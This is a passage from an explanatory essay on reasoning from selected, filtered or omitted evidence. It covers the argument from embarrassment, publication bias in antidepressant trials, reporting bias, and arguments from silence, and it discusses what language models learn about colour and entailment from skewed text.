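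The baptism of Jesus by John the Baptist is the standard example of the argument from embarrassment. John baptised people for the forgiveness of sins, but Christians came to believe that Jesus had none. The baptism could also make Jesus look inferior to John. In Matthew's gospel, John protests that Jesus ought to be baptising him, and the Gospel of John leaves the baptism out. The historian E. P. Sanders counted the event among the few facts about Jesus that are "almost beyond dispute." Meier (1999), in *The Present State of the Third Quest for the Historical Jesus*, says the case for it rests largely on embarrassment, which he considers one of the criteria that have survived scholarly debate.

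Hansen, in *The Indisputable Fact of the Baptism*, replies that the argument treats early Christians as if they all held the same beliefs. The changes in the later gospels may show that the baptism troubled their authors, but Mark, usually thought to be the earliest of the four, reports it without apology. If Mark did not believe that Jesus had always been sinless, he had nothing to be embarrassed about. Hansen also disputes that the gospels are independent evidence for the baptism, since Matthew and Luke may have taken the story from Mark or from each other. She concludes that there is too little evidence to call the baptism historical. Most scholars disagree with her, but her objection does show that the argument needs evidence about the person who first told the story.

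The healing of a blind man in Mark's gospel raises the same problem. Jesus puts saliva on the man's eyes and asks what he can see. The man sees people who look like trees walking, so Jesus lays hands on him again. A healer who needs saliva and a second attempt could seem embarrassing, and neither Matthew nor Luke includes the story. But Bible Odyssey reports the objection that Mark had a use for it, because the man's partial sight illustrates the disciples' partial understanding of Jesus at first.

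Uncertainty about the author's feelings weakens the evidence here as much as uncertainty about payment weakened the review. Suppose an embarrassed author would include such a story 10% of the time if it were true and 0.5% of the time if it were false, a ratio of 20. An author who liked the story as an image might include it 40% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, a ratio of 2. If a historian thinks Mark is equally likely to have been either kind of author, the average chances are 25% and 10.25%, and the ratio is about 2.4. These figures are also invented, but they show why a historian has to be quite sure the author was embarrassed before the criterion provides much evidence.

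Some scholars want to abandon the approach. Keith, in *The Narratives of the Gospels and the Historical Jesus*, argues that it depends on separating authentic memories of Jesus from later interpretation, even though people interpret their memories from the start. He thinks historians should instead explain how early Christians came to see Jesus as they did. Defenders such as Tobias Hägerland and Robert Webb reply that the criteria can still support judgments of probability if scholars use them carefully. Keith answers that this weaker claim does not fit a method designed to recover memories free of interpretation.

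The defenders seem right that a story can raise or lower the probability of an event even if nobody remembered the event without interpreting it. Joyce's scene is evidence about the railings, though everything else in it is fiction. But Joyce's letter to his aunt survives, so we know he cared whether the climb was possible. Mark left no such letter about the blind man, so historians have to guess what he felt about the story mainly from how he tells it.

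## Allowing for what editors and publishers selected

A careful author with no motive to mislead can still leave readers with a false picture, because other people decide which texts those readers see. If an editor prints one letter out of fifty, or a company publishes three of its five trials, a reader may check every published sentence and find nothing wrong. *Filtered Evidence*, a page on the discussion site LessWrong, calls evidence "filtered" when someone selected it because it supports or opposes a hypothesis.

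*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (Zack Davis, 2019) describes a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. In 10,000 flips it lands tails about 100 times, so a reporter who wants people to think it favours tails can show them about 100 true reports of tails. Anyone who believes the reporter is impartial will be badly wrong about the coin, and checking the reports one by one will not help, because each one is true.

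### The clever arguer

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, does the arithmetic for a less extreme coin, which lands on its favoured side two times in three. The listener starts out thinking that heads and tails are equally likely to be the favoured side. A speaker flips the coin ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The right conclusion depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

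| The speaker's rule | Odds that the coin favours heads | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Report flips 4, 6 and 9, whatever they show | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Report every head and no tails | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| Report flips 4, 6 and 9 only if all ten flips together make it more than 98% probable that the coin favours heads | about 101 to 1 | 99% |

Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. A speaker who reports every head, and reports three in ten flips, has revealed that the other seven were tails, so the ten flips together lower the odds. A speaker who reports only when the probability that the coin favours heads has reached 98% has revealed that at least eight of the ten flips were heads. Yudkowsky gives no figure for this last rule, but the odds follow from the same arithmetic.

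Yudkowsky applies the idea to a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer may not lie but may leave things out. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds are more likely to have. Every such remark is evidence, but with enough signs to choose from, the arguer could make any box sound promising. Yudkowsky's solution, like Shafer's for the three prisoners, is for the listener to reason from the fact that someone trying to sell the box chose to mention the stamp.

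Suppose there are ten signs, each present on two-thirds of the boxes with diamonds and one-third of the empty ones, independently of the others. If the arguer mentions every sign the box has, the calculation is the same as for the coin. The chance of a diamond is 6% if he makes three points, 50% if he makes five, and 94% if he makes seven. In the discussion below his essay, Yudkowsky adds that the listener's confidence should rise while the arguer is talking and drop when he says "Therefore", because he has then run out of points. In this example, the probability is 81% when the arguer has just made his fifth point and may have more to come, and it falls to 50% if he stops there.

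The listener needs to know the arguer's rule to work this out. Abram Demski argued in "Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard" (2020) that allowing for every possible rule requires an impossible calculation. Suppose Carol says only true things, but any computer program might describe how she picks them. Before weighing the programs against one another, the listener has to discard those that would ever make Carol say something false. No general method can do this, because it requires knowing everything each program would ever produce. The listener therefore cannot weigh the true program correctly against the rest, even if it is on the list.

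This result covers the worst case. The calculation is easy for a listener who knows that Carol reports every head and no tails. But the result suggests that readers can only compare a few plausible rules and should expect to miss the right one sometimes.

Davis worries more about rules that many people share. Readers can catch one reporter who hides tails by comparing her reports with everyone else's. But if a whole town punishes people for reporting tails, honest residents will keep quiet about them too, and comparing their reports won't expose the omission. Davis suggests that people who filter their reports should at least tell readers how, so that readers can correct for it.

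### How selection lowers the share of true findings

Scientific journals have long preferred positive results, which seem to show an effect. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their tests detect 80% of true effects and give false positives for 5% of false hypotheses. They will get 80 positive results from the true hypotheses and 45 from the 900 false ones. If journals print only positive results, readers see these 125, of which 64% are true. A positive result is 16 times as likely if the hypothesis is true, so it raises the prior odds of 1:9 to 16:9.

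*P-values* (2016) gives the general formula for the share of positive results that are false. If h is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, it is:

(1 − h) × false-positive rate / ( h × power + (1 − h) × false-positive rate )

Suppose that each team tries five independent analyses and reports a positive result if any of them succeeds. Five attempts will almost always detect a true effect, so the true hypotheses yield about 100 positive results. The chance that at least one of five attempts gives a false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%, so the false hypotheses yield about 204. Only 33% of the positive results are now true, and the likelihood ratio has fallen from 16 to 4.4. The papers could look the same as before, because each team accurately reports one analysis and leaves out the other four.

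In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) used a model of this sort to reach the conclusion in his title. He argued that a finding is less likely to be true when studies are small, when researchers have money at stake or more freedom in how they analyse their data, and when more teams are seeking the same result. In a reply with the same title, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect. But they found his proof partly circular, because his model limits even the best studies to providing modest evidence.

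Evidence from real journals also seems less bleak. Jager and Leek (2013), in *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true*, collected 5,322 p-values from the abstracts of medical papers and concluded that about 14% of the significant results might be false. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* (2023) describes the 14% estimate as sizeable but inconsistent with the claim that most published results are false. With the power and error rate used above, 14% would mean that about 28% of the tested hypotheses were true, not 10%.

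Another check is to repeat the studies. If new teams repeated all the positive results with 80% power and a single planned analysis, 53% would replicate in the example with one analysis per team, and 30% in the example with five. Replication Index, a site about the reliability of research, cites a 2026 study by Tyner and colleagues in which about half of the originally significant claims held up. That is closer to the first example, although the real studies may have had different power and priors. Some fields have done far worse. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, cite a survey of links between genes and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links that researchers had studied at least three times replicated consistently. They also show how much a successful replication raises the probability that a finding is true. In the example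 with five analyses, one success in a fresh study with a single planned analysis would raise it from 33% to 89%.

These calculations treat every hypothesis as either true or false, but a drug can work a little or a lot. Selection can also exaggerate a real effect, and to measure the exaggeration, someone has to find the unpublished results.

### The antidepressant trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a record of such results. A company that wants to sell a new drug must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in its application, state its methods in advance, and later hand over the results, good or bad. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's records on 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published. The records covered 74 trials with 12,564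 patients. The FDA counted a trial as positive if the drug clearly beat a placebo on the main outcome the company had specified in advance.

| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Appeared in a journal as positive | Appeared as not positive | Never appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 of 51 trials (94%) reported as positive. The FDA judged 38 of 74 (51%) to be positive. Eleven trials that the FDA considered negative or questionable were published as positive. Their articles highlighted a different, favourable result as if it had been the main one, and nine left out the planned main result altogether.

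The table also gives a likelihood ratio for a favourable article. A positive trial had a 97% chance of being published as positive, and any other trial had a 31% chance, so the ratio is about 3.2. An article that reported success was therefore still evidence that the trial had succeeded, and the FDA had judged the trial positive for 37 of the 48 such articles.

Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes, which are the difference between the average results on the drug and on the placebo, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much patients' results vary). The average effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's records, so the published effect was about a third larger. For individual drugs, the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%. In the FDA's data, the average was 0.37 for trials that were published in a journal and 0.15 for those that were not. The missing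 trials therefore explain about 0.06 of the 0.10 gap, and the way articles reported the published trials explains about 0.04.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and researchers had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had turned them down. Leng and Leng, in *Unintended Consequences*, describe an earlier survey that points to the researchers. In 1987 Kay Dickersin and colleagues asked researchers who had published clinical trials about their unpublished work, and 156 replied. Only 14% of their completed but unpublished trials supported the theory they were testing, compared with 55% of their published ones. Many researchers, it seemed, had not bothered to write up a negative result.

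A negative trial that does reach a journal may still be hard to recognise or find. de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, followed 105 antidepressant trials, including the original 74. The FDA judged 52 of them negative or questionable, and 25 of these reached a journal. Ten of the 25 were published as positive. Most of the other 15 were written up in a way that made their results sound better than they were. One article reported a non-significant main result but concluded that the drug had worked better than placebo. Only four articles stated unambiguously that the treatment had not worked better than placebo. Other researchers also cited positive trials about three times as often as negative ones.

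Trials of newer antidepressants have been reported more accurately. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in a follow-up also titled *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven were published as negative, six were not published, and two appeared only in a combined analysis that highlighted a favourable result. The share of negative trials that journals reported accurately rose from 11% for the older drugs, by a slightly revised count, to 47% for the newer ones. The newer drugs' average effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's records. This gap disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

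Leading medical journals had meanwhile begun requiring researchers to register trials before starting them, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials in the United States. Turner and colleagues think these rules probably played a major part in the improvement, but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have had a similar effect without them.

The problem extends beyond antidepressants. In *Unpublished trials of alprazolam XR and their influence on its apparent efficacy*, Ahn-Horst and Turner (2023) used the same approach to study a drug for panic disorder. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that they found five trials. Three had been published in a journal, and only one of the five had a clearly positive outcome.

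Selective publication also occurs when no company has something to sell. *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment for Major Depressive Disorder?* covers trials of psychotherapy for depression funded by US government grants. Of the 55 trials that began, 13 led to no publication. The researchers asked the investigators for the missing data, and adding what they received lowered the average effect size compared with control conditions from 0.52 to 0.39.

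### Accurate stories and a distorted picture

Journalists filter scientific results again before the public sees them. *The Best Paper You'll Read Today* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall, 2023) uses a computer model to study how this affects readers' beliefs. Each event in the model has a numerical value, such as the severity of a hurricane season, and the values follow a bell curve. Zero is what the public considers normal, which may not be the true average. Journalists report some of the events, and in each simulation readers use 1,000 reports to estimate the average and spread of the values.

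The researchers studied exaggeration, in which journalists multiply the true value, and two practices that don't involve reporting anything false. Under "extremity bias", journalists report only events that are far enough from zero. Under "fair reporting", they match every event on one side of zero with an event on the other side, however rare events on that other side are.

Suppose hurricane seasons are scored for severity on a scale where 0 is normal, and their true average is 1 with a standard deviation of 1. If journalists report only the seasons that score more than 1 away from 0, the average reported season has a severity of about 1.66. If they instead report one milder-than-normal season for each worse-than-normal one, the average falls to about 0.38. Readers who assume the reported seasons are typical will estimate the average at roughly these figures, even though every report was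 accurate.

Both distortions depend on what people already consider normal. If the public is wrong about what a normal season is, that error affects which seasons seem newsworthy and what seems balanced, so it can help produce further errors.

In some simulations, readers also had confirmation bias, meaning they tended to ignore reports far from what they already believed. Because journalists with extremity bias reported no moderate events, some of these readers settled on one extreme and some on the other, even when the true average lay halfway between. Fair reporting had on average made readers more accurate by offsetting exaggeration and extremity bias, but it made readers with confirmation bias less accurate.

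Readers in the model never suspect that journalists select which events to report, so the results describe people who make no allowance for that selection. A reader who knew that moderate seasons are never reported could correct much of the error. Mohseni and colleagues recommend that journalists who report an extreme event also describe the wider range of events it came from, which would make that correction easier. They warn that their model is a source of hypotheses to test, and that it omits heavily partisan outlets, where requiring journalists to report both sides would probably help.

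### Working out what the filter would have let through

Suppose an investment company's brochure lists three funds that have beaten the market in each of the past five years as proof that its managers are skilled. The figures are correct. A reader should first identify the pool, which is everything that could have appeared in the brochure. Here it is every fund the company has ever run, including any it has closed. The reader should then identify the filter, which is five winning years in a row.

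The reader can then ask what would have been selected if the claim were false. If the managers have no skill and each fund has an even chance of beating the market in any year, one fund in 32 will beat it five years in a row. A company that has run 100 funds can expect about three such funds by luck alone, so the brochure is poor evidence of skill. If the company has only ever run three funds, and their results are independent, the chance of getting the same brochure by luck is 1 in 32,768.

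Yudkowsky warns that readers who know about filters can misuse the idea to dismiss anything they dislike. People who are annoyed by an argument usually know the subject and their own side's best points already, so they have no reason to assume that unseen evidence in their favour exists. The blue stamp still makes a diamond more likely. Caution about filtered evidence applies mainly to someone new to a subject who has heard only one side.

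A reader who dismissed all 48 favourable articles on the antidepressant trials would lose the 37 that the FDA agreed with. The average effect in the full records was about a quarter smaller than in the journals, but it was not zero. *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment of adults with major depressive disorder* combined 522 trials with 116,477 patients, after an exhaustive search for published and unpublished data. All 21 drugs worked better than a placebo, though mostly by a modest amount.

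The best way to judge how much to discount a text is to find a source with a different filter. Courts do this by hearing two opposed sides, each with a motive to bring up what the other leaves out. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as a single curious investigator when there are two possible answers, but less well when there are many.

More sources will not help if they were all selected in the same way. Leng and Leng describe the neurologist Steven Greenberg's investigation of a claim about a protein in a muscle-wasting disease. At least 200 papers had presented the claim as fact, but of the first ten studies to test it, four supported it and six did not. Later papers cited these ten studies 214 times, and 94% of those citations were to the four supportive ones. Nearly every chain of citations back to the original data ran through four review articles, none of which cited the unsupportive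 studies, so anyone who followed the references would have found what looked like agreement.

Trial registers are useful because researchers enter a study before they know its results. *Registering transparency*, a history of the World Health Organization's register, credits a 1986 review by Simes with showing that conclusions about a treatment could change dramatically depending on which sources a reviewer included. Where no register exists, grant records and complete archives can serve the same purpose.

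Even a complete archive covers only a selected set of cases. Turner and colleagues looked only at drugs and doses that the FDA had approved, so their 74 trials would not include those of an antidepressant that failed every trial. Their figures show how far the journals exaggerated the benefits of drugs that reached the market, but a reader who wants to know how often new antidepressants work would also need records of the drugs that never reached it.

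## Drawing conclusions from what is stated and what is left out

Authors also leave things out before an editor sees the text. They omit most of what they know, usually with no wish to mislead, because readers already know it or wouldn't care. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice included this habit in his principles of conversation. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so people rarely mention that a visitor has two legs.

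A reader who remembers the maxim can learn things that a text never states. A "No swimming" sign beside a lake is evidence that people swim there or want to, since councils seldom pay for signs against things nobody does. Suppose councils put up the sign at 30% of the lakes where people try to swim and at 1% of the others. The sign then has a likelihood ratio of 30 for the claim that people try to swim there.

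A denial can even be evidence for what it denies. Suppose one baby food in 1,000 contains broken glass. Customers complain about glass in half of those cases, and mistakenly in 0.5% of the others. The manufacturer always responds to complaints by announcing that its food contains no glass, and otherwise never mentions glass. The announcement is 100 times as likely if the food contains glass as if it doesn't, so a reader who knew nothing of the complaints should raise the probability of glass from 0.1% to about 9%. A reader who already knew about the complaints should ignore the announcement, because the manufacturer would have made it whether or not the food contained glass.

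Adjectives also show what a writer expects readers to assume. "Black sheep" can stand for the odd one out in a family because most sheep are white. Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* gives the example of "a blue pencil", which suggests that pencils are not always blue. Someone who only counted such phrases could easily conclude that the color named is the usual one.

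### Why counting mentions gives the wrong frequencies

Suppose that 1% of sheep are black, and that writers mention the colour of half the black sheep they write about but only one in 200 of the white ones. In texts about 10,000 sheep, "black sheep" and "white sheep" will each appear about 50 times, though white sheep are 99 times as common. The general rule is:

mentions of A / mentions of B = (frequency of A / frequency of B) × (chance of mentioning A / chance of mentioning B)

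Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme measured it in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". People wrote about eyes roughly 390 times as often as spleens, although nearly everyone has both. They could also compare web mentions of crashes with official American figures.

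| Vehicle | Crashes in the United States, 2006 | Mentions in the web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The web text also covers other years and countries, so the last column is only a rough guide. But it suggests that a plane crash gets something like 18,000 times as much written attention as a car crash.

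People write about what they value as well as what surprises them, so a report on a forest fire gives the number of homes destroyed but not the number of chipmunks killed. An unusual fact may go unmentioned because it is trivial, like a scratch on someone's left arm. Genre also affects what gets reported, since sports pages cover matches far more thoroughly than burglaries. Cyc, a project to enter common knowledge into a computer largely by hand, is an extreme example of how selective coverage can mislead. According to its founder, Douglas Lenat, the system once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all its entries for people from that time were about famous ones.

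Repetition is not a reliable sign of truth. Gordon and Van Durme used Knext, a program that extracts general claims from text. It found 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. In an earlier evaluation of 480 of Knext's claims, those it had found at least twice seemed more acceptable to the judges than those it had found once, but further repetitions made almost no difference.

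Gordon and Van Durme recommend looking at what writers take for granted. Someone who writes "both my legs hurt" assumes that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day. Sentences like these are good evidence of what is normal because their writers rely on readers' expectations. The bias still affects them, though. "Plane that crashed" is more common than "plane that landed", so a reader who wants to know how often planes crash needs a source that records every flight.

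### When silence is evidence

In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "Silver Blaze", someone takes a racehorse from its stable at night and the dog on guard doesn't bark. Sherlock Holmes concludes that the dog knew the visitor. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (2012) treats this as an example of the argument from silence, in which historians infer that something did not happen because no text mentions it. According to the essay, such an argument is best judged by how much authority the person making it seems to have and how willing the audience is to accept it. Those factors may explain why people find the argument persuasive, but whether Holmes was right depends on how likely the dog was to bark at a stranger.

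The calculation needs one new quantity, d, which is the probability that the reader would have seen a text about the event if it had happened. If nobody would have reported the event falsely, then:

P(event | silence) = P(event) × (1 − d) / ( P(event) × (1 − d) + 1 − P(event) )

Suppose the reader gives the event a 50% probability before considering the silence. If d is 0.9, silence lowers the probability to 0.1/1.1, or 9%. If d is 0.2, silence lowers it only to 0.8/1.8, or 44%. So the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong in principle, but nearly right when d is small.

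People easily overestimate d, because several things have to go right before a modern reader can see a record. The philosopher Timothy McGrew splits d into three questions, which Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* applies to a dispute about the gospels. Would the author have noticed the event? Would an author who noticed it have written it down? Would the record have survived and come to the attention of historians today? Multiplying the three probabilities gives a minimum estimate of d, since the news could also have reached us another way.

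| Probability of each of the three steps | Their product | Probability of the event after silence, from an even prior |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 12% |
| 90% | 73% | 21% |
| 67% | 30% | 41% |
| 50% | 13% | 47% |

One weak step is enough to make an argument from silence weak. Suppose a historian doubts a report that an earthquake struck a medieval town, because the local monastery's annals do not mention one. The monks would certainly have felt it, and there is a 90% chance that they would have recorded it. But if only 30% of the annals from those years survive, the chance that we would have a record of the earthquake is 27%. If the historian initially thought the earthquake was 50% likely, the silence lowers that only to 42%. Further proof that the monks were careful would hardly change this, because the main problem is that most of the annals are lost.

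More sources can help if they are independent. If the earthquake happened and each of ten towns had a 20% chance of leaving us a record of it, the probability that none did is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Finding no record would then lower a 50% prior that it happened to about 10%. But if all ten towns kept their records in one library that later burned down, ten missing records may be little more informative than one. The absence of physical remains is often better evidence than the absence of texts. People who live somewhere for a generation leave broken pots behind whether or not anyone writes about them, and fired clay lasts much longer than paper.

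Milstead's case depends on two authors in sequence. In 1874 the English writer Walter Cassels argued that the gospels of Luke and John either did not exist in the time of Papias, an early second-century bishop, or had no authority yet. Papias's own book is lost, so Cassels relied on Eusebius, a church historian who wrote about two centuries later and does not say that Papias used either gospel. For a mention to reach us, Papias had to notice the gospels' standing, write about it, and have his words survive until Eusebius could read them. Eusebius then had to notice the remark and record it, and his own text had to survive. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that the gospels existed and had authority in Papias's time. If each of the six steps has a probability of 95%, the silence lowers that to 21%, but if each has a probability of 60%, it lowers it only to 49%.

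Milstead accepts that both men were well placed to notice, and puts the probability of that step at 80% to 95% for each. It is more doubtful that Eusebius would have recorded it. Cassels's critic J. B. Lightfoot argued that Eusebius aimed to report early uses of disputed books, and had no reason to list every use of gospels that all his readers accepted. Lightfoot could check this against a surviving letter by Clement of Rome, which refers openly to Paul's first letter to the Corinthians. Eusebius mentions only Clement's borrowings from the Letter to the Hebrews, whose authorship was disputed. If Lightfoot was right, Eusebius was following Grice's maxim, and his silence about Papias is about what we should expect if Papias knew both gospels well.

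### Silence as bad news

The monks' annals went missing for reasons unrelated to their contents, but sellers may keep quiet about a test because they know the result is bad. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, buyers should assume the worst about anything a seller withholds.

Suppose inspectors give every restaurant a hygiene rating from 1 to 5, and each rating is equally common. Owners may display their rating or keep it private, but they can't display a false one. If customers assume that a restaurant with no rating on display has the average rating, 3, then owners with a 4 or 5 will display theirs. The remaining restaurants average only 2, so once customers realise this, owners with a 3 will display theirs too. That lowers the average of the rest to 1.5, so owners with a 2 also display theirs. In the end, only owners with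 a 1 keep their rating private, and customers can infer that a restaurant with no rating on display has a 1.

The argument assumes that displaying a rating is free and that customers know every owner has one. Suppose instead that inspectors have visited only half the restaurants, chosen at random, and customers can't tell which. Out of 100 restaurants, 50 have no rating to display, and their average quality is 3. Another 20 have a 1 or a 2 and are hiding it. The 70 silent restaurants average about 2.6, so an owner with a 2 gains by staying silent and an owner with a 3 does not. Silence still suggests below-average quality, but 71% of the silent owners have no rating to hide. Trial registers are useful partly because once readers know that a company ran a trial, the company can't withhold the result and pretend the trial never took place.

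The argument also holds only if customers think it through. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where one player could disclose private information to another. Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the other player to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback. Readers seldom get that feedback outside the laboratory. For example, a customer who eats at a restaurant that displays no rating may never learn how the inspectors rated it.

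The experiments on paid advice found that people adjust sensibly for an adviser's bonus when they are told about it. Withheld information is harder to allow for, since nothing on the page prompts the reader to think of it. One remedy is for readers to list beforehand what they would expect an honest, well-informed author to include. With such a list, a reader is more likely to notice that a prospectus for a flat gives the floor area, the view and the age of the boiler but leaves out the service charges.

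### What language models learned about colour

Language models learn from the same skewed record. A model trained only on text has never seen a banana, and if it learned only how often words occur together, it would inherit the reporting bias of that text. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such a model to an octopus that picks up human language underwater and has no experience of life on land.

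Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, tested the idea with colours. They asked online workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours, then compared the ratings with a large collection of digitised books. In the books, "green banana" was more than four times as common as "yellow banana". A colour word accompanied 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20.3% of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as shirts. Grice's maxim predicts this difference, because readers can guess the colour of a carrot but not of a shirt.

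The researchers then had language models complete sentences such as "Most bananas are". For the 198 objects with one typical colour, the best text-only model gave the right colour 42.9% of the time. Picking the colour that most often came before the object's name in the books gave the right answer 43.9% of the time. Overall, the models' colour rankings matched the books more closely than they matched the workers' ratings. This was less true of models that had learned from images as well as text.

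A year later, *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test on much larger models and got different results.

| Source of the answer | Correct on all 521 objects | Correct on objects with one typical colour |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts from the books | 36.3% | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa, 335 million parameters | 37.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-3, about 175 billion parameters | 63.1% | 82.3% |
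| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 64.9% | 80.8% |

The prompts for the two larger models included five worked examples. Without them PaLM scored 42.6% on the full set, so part of the improvement came from showing the model what kind of answer to give. RoBERTa had an easier test, which kept the best result from ten differently worded prompts for each object. Liu and colleagues compared three sizes of PaLM and found that the correlation with human judgements rose from 0.53 in the smallest model to 0.66 in the largest, while the correlation with the books fell from 0.62 to 0.60. They also examined ten of the largest PaLM's mistakes and found only one answer that was clearly wrong, a red picnic basket.

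Liu and colleagues could not tell how the larger models had overcome the bias. The word counts covered only two- and three-word phrases, so the models may have picked up typical colours from longer passages. They may also have learned that "most bananas" is a different subject from "this banana", and that unusual colours seldom follow the word "most". The models in both experiments are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but they show that the most common phrase in a training set need not become the model's answer.

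### Reading entailment from probabilities

Omissions may also help a model learn what sentences mean. Someone who writes "I have two cats" is unlikely to continue with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or with "I have a cat", which adds nothing. Since meaning affects which sentence comes next, a model might need to track some of that meaning to predict well.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, turned this idea into a theorem about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat", but not the other way round.

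They begin with an unrealistic author who picks true sentences at random. If p(x, y) is the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y, then for such an author x entails y exactly when:

p(x, y) = p(x, x)

Suppose John is equally likely to have 0, 1, 2 or 3 cats, and the author knows how many. At each step the author chooses at random between stopping and writing either of the two sentences about John, as long as the sentence is true. The author has three options each time if John has two or three cats, but only two if he has one cat, because "at least two" is then false.

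| The text begins | Probability |
|---|---|
| "At least two", then "at least one" | 1/18 = 5.6% |
| "At least two", then "at least two" again | 1/18 = 5.6% |
| "At least one", then "at least two" | 1/18 = 5.6% |
| "At least one", then "at least one" again | 17/144 = 11.8% |

The first two probabilities are equal, so "at least two" entails "at least one". The last two differ, so "at least one" does not entail "at least two". A model that had learned these probabilities perfectly would contain enough information to determine which sentence entails the other, even though nobody had told it what the sentences meant.

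Real authors try to be informative, so the main theorem uses a different kind of author, named after Grice, who weighs what a text tells the reader against the effort of writing it:

p(z | w) ∝ exp( α × I(z; w) − c(z) )

Here w is the true situation as the author sees it, and z is the text. I(z; w) measures how much z helps the reader to identify that situation. It is the logarithm of the probability the reader gives to w after reading, minus the logarithm of the probability before. The cost of the text, such as its length, is c(z), and α sets how much the author cares about being informative. The formula resembles the one for the motivated adviser, but this author is trying only to inform. For such authors, x entails y exactly when:

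p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end)

"End" means that the author stops there. The left side compares adding y after x with stopping after x. If x entails y, neither option adds information for the reader, so only the effort of writing y affects the choice. The right side makes the same comparison after the author has already written y. Repeating y adds no information either, so the two ratios are equal.

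In a made-up collection, 20,000 texts consist only of "I have two cats" and 50,000 only of "I have a cat". Others continue as follows.

| First sentence | Texts that stop there | Texts that continue "I have a cat" | Texts that continue "I have two cats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have two cats" | 20,000 | 200 | 200 |
| "I have a cat" | 50,000 | 500 | 5,000 |

"I have two cats" entails "I have a cat" if the two sides of the test are equal. The left side is 200 divided by 20,000 and the right side is 500 divided by 50,000. Both are 1%, so the entailment holds. In the other direction, the left side is 5,000 divided by 50,000, or 10%, and the right side is 200 divided by 20,000, or 1%, so "I have a cat" does not entail "I have two cats".

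The theorem needed a correction. If x does not entail y, authors are more inclined to add y in situations where y is true and cannot add it in situations where y is false. These effects can cancel out, and Merrill and his co-authors later acknowledged that the test can wrongly report an entailment between rare sentences that nearly contradict each other.

The test also needs an enormous amount of text. Merrill and colleagues estimated that simple counting would work for four-word sentences with about 10 billion training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 learned from. Ten-word sentences would need about 10 million times as many. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the formula uses the probability that an author writes the same sentence twice in a row. Authors seldom do this, so training does little to teach a model to estimate that probability well.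 In a tiny artificial language with three possible situations and simulated authors, the test separated entailed pairs of sentences from other pairs better than chance.

### Authors who repeat themselves

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real sentences with a range of models, from GPT-2 to the largest Llama 2. They gave each pair of sentences a score:

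score = log( p(x, y) / p(x, end) ) − log( p(y, y) / p(y, end) )

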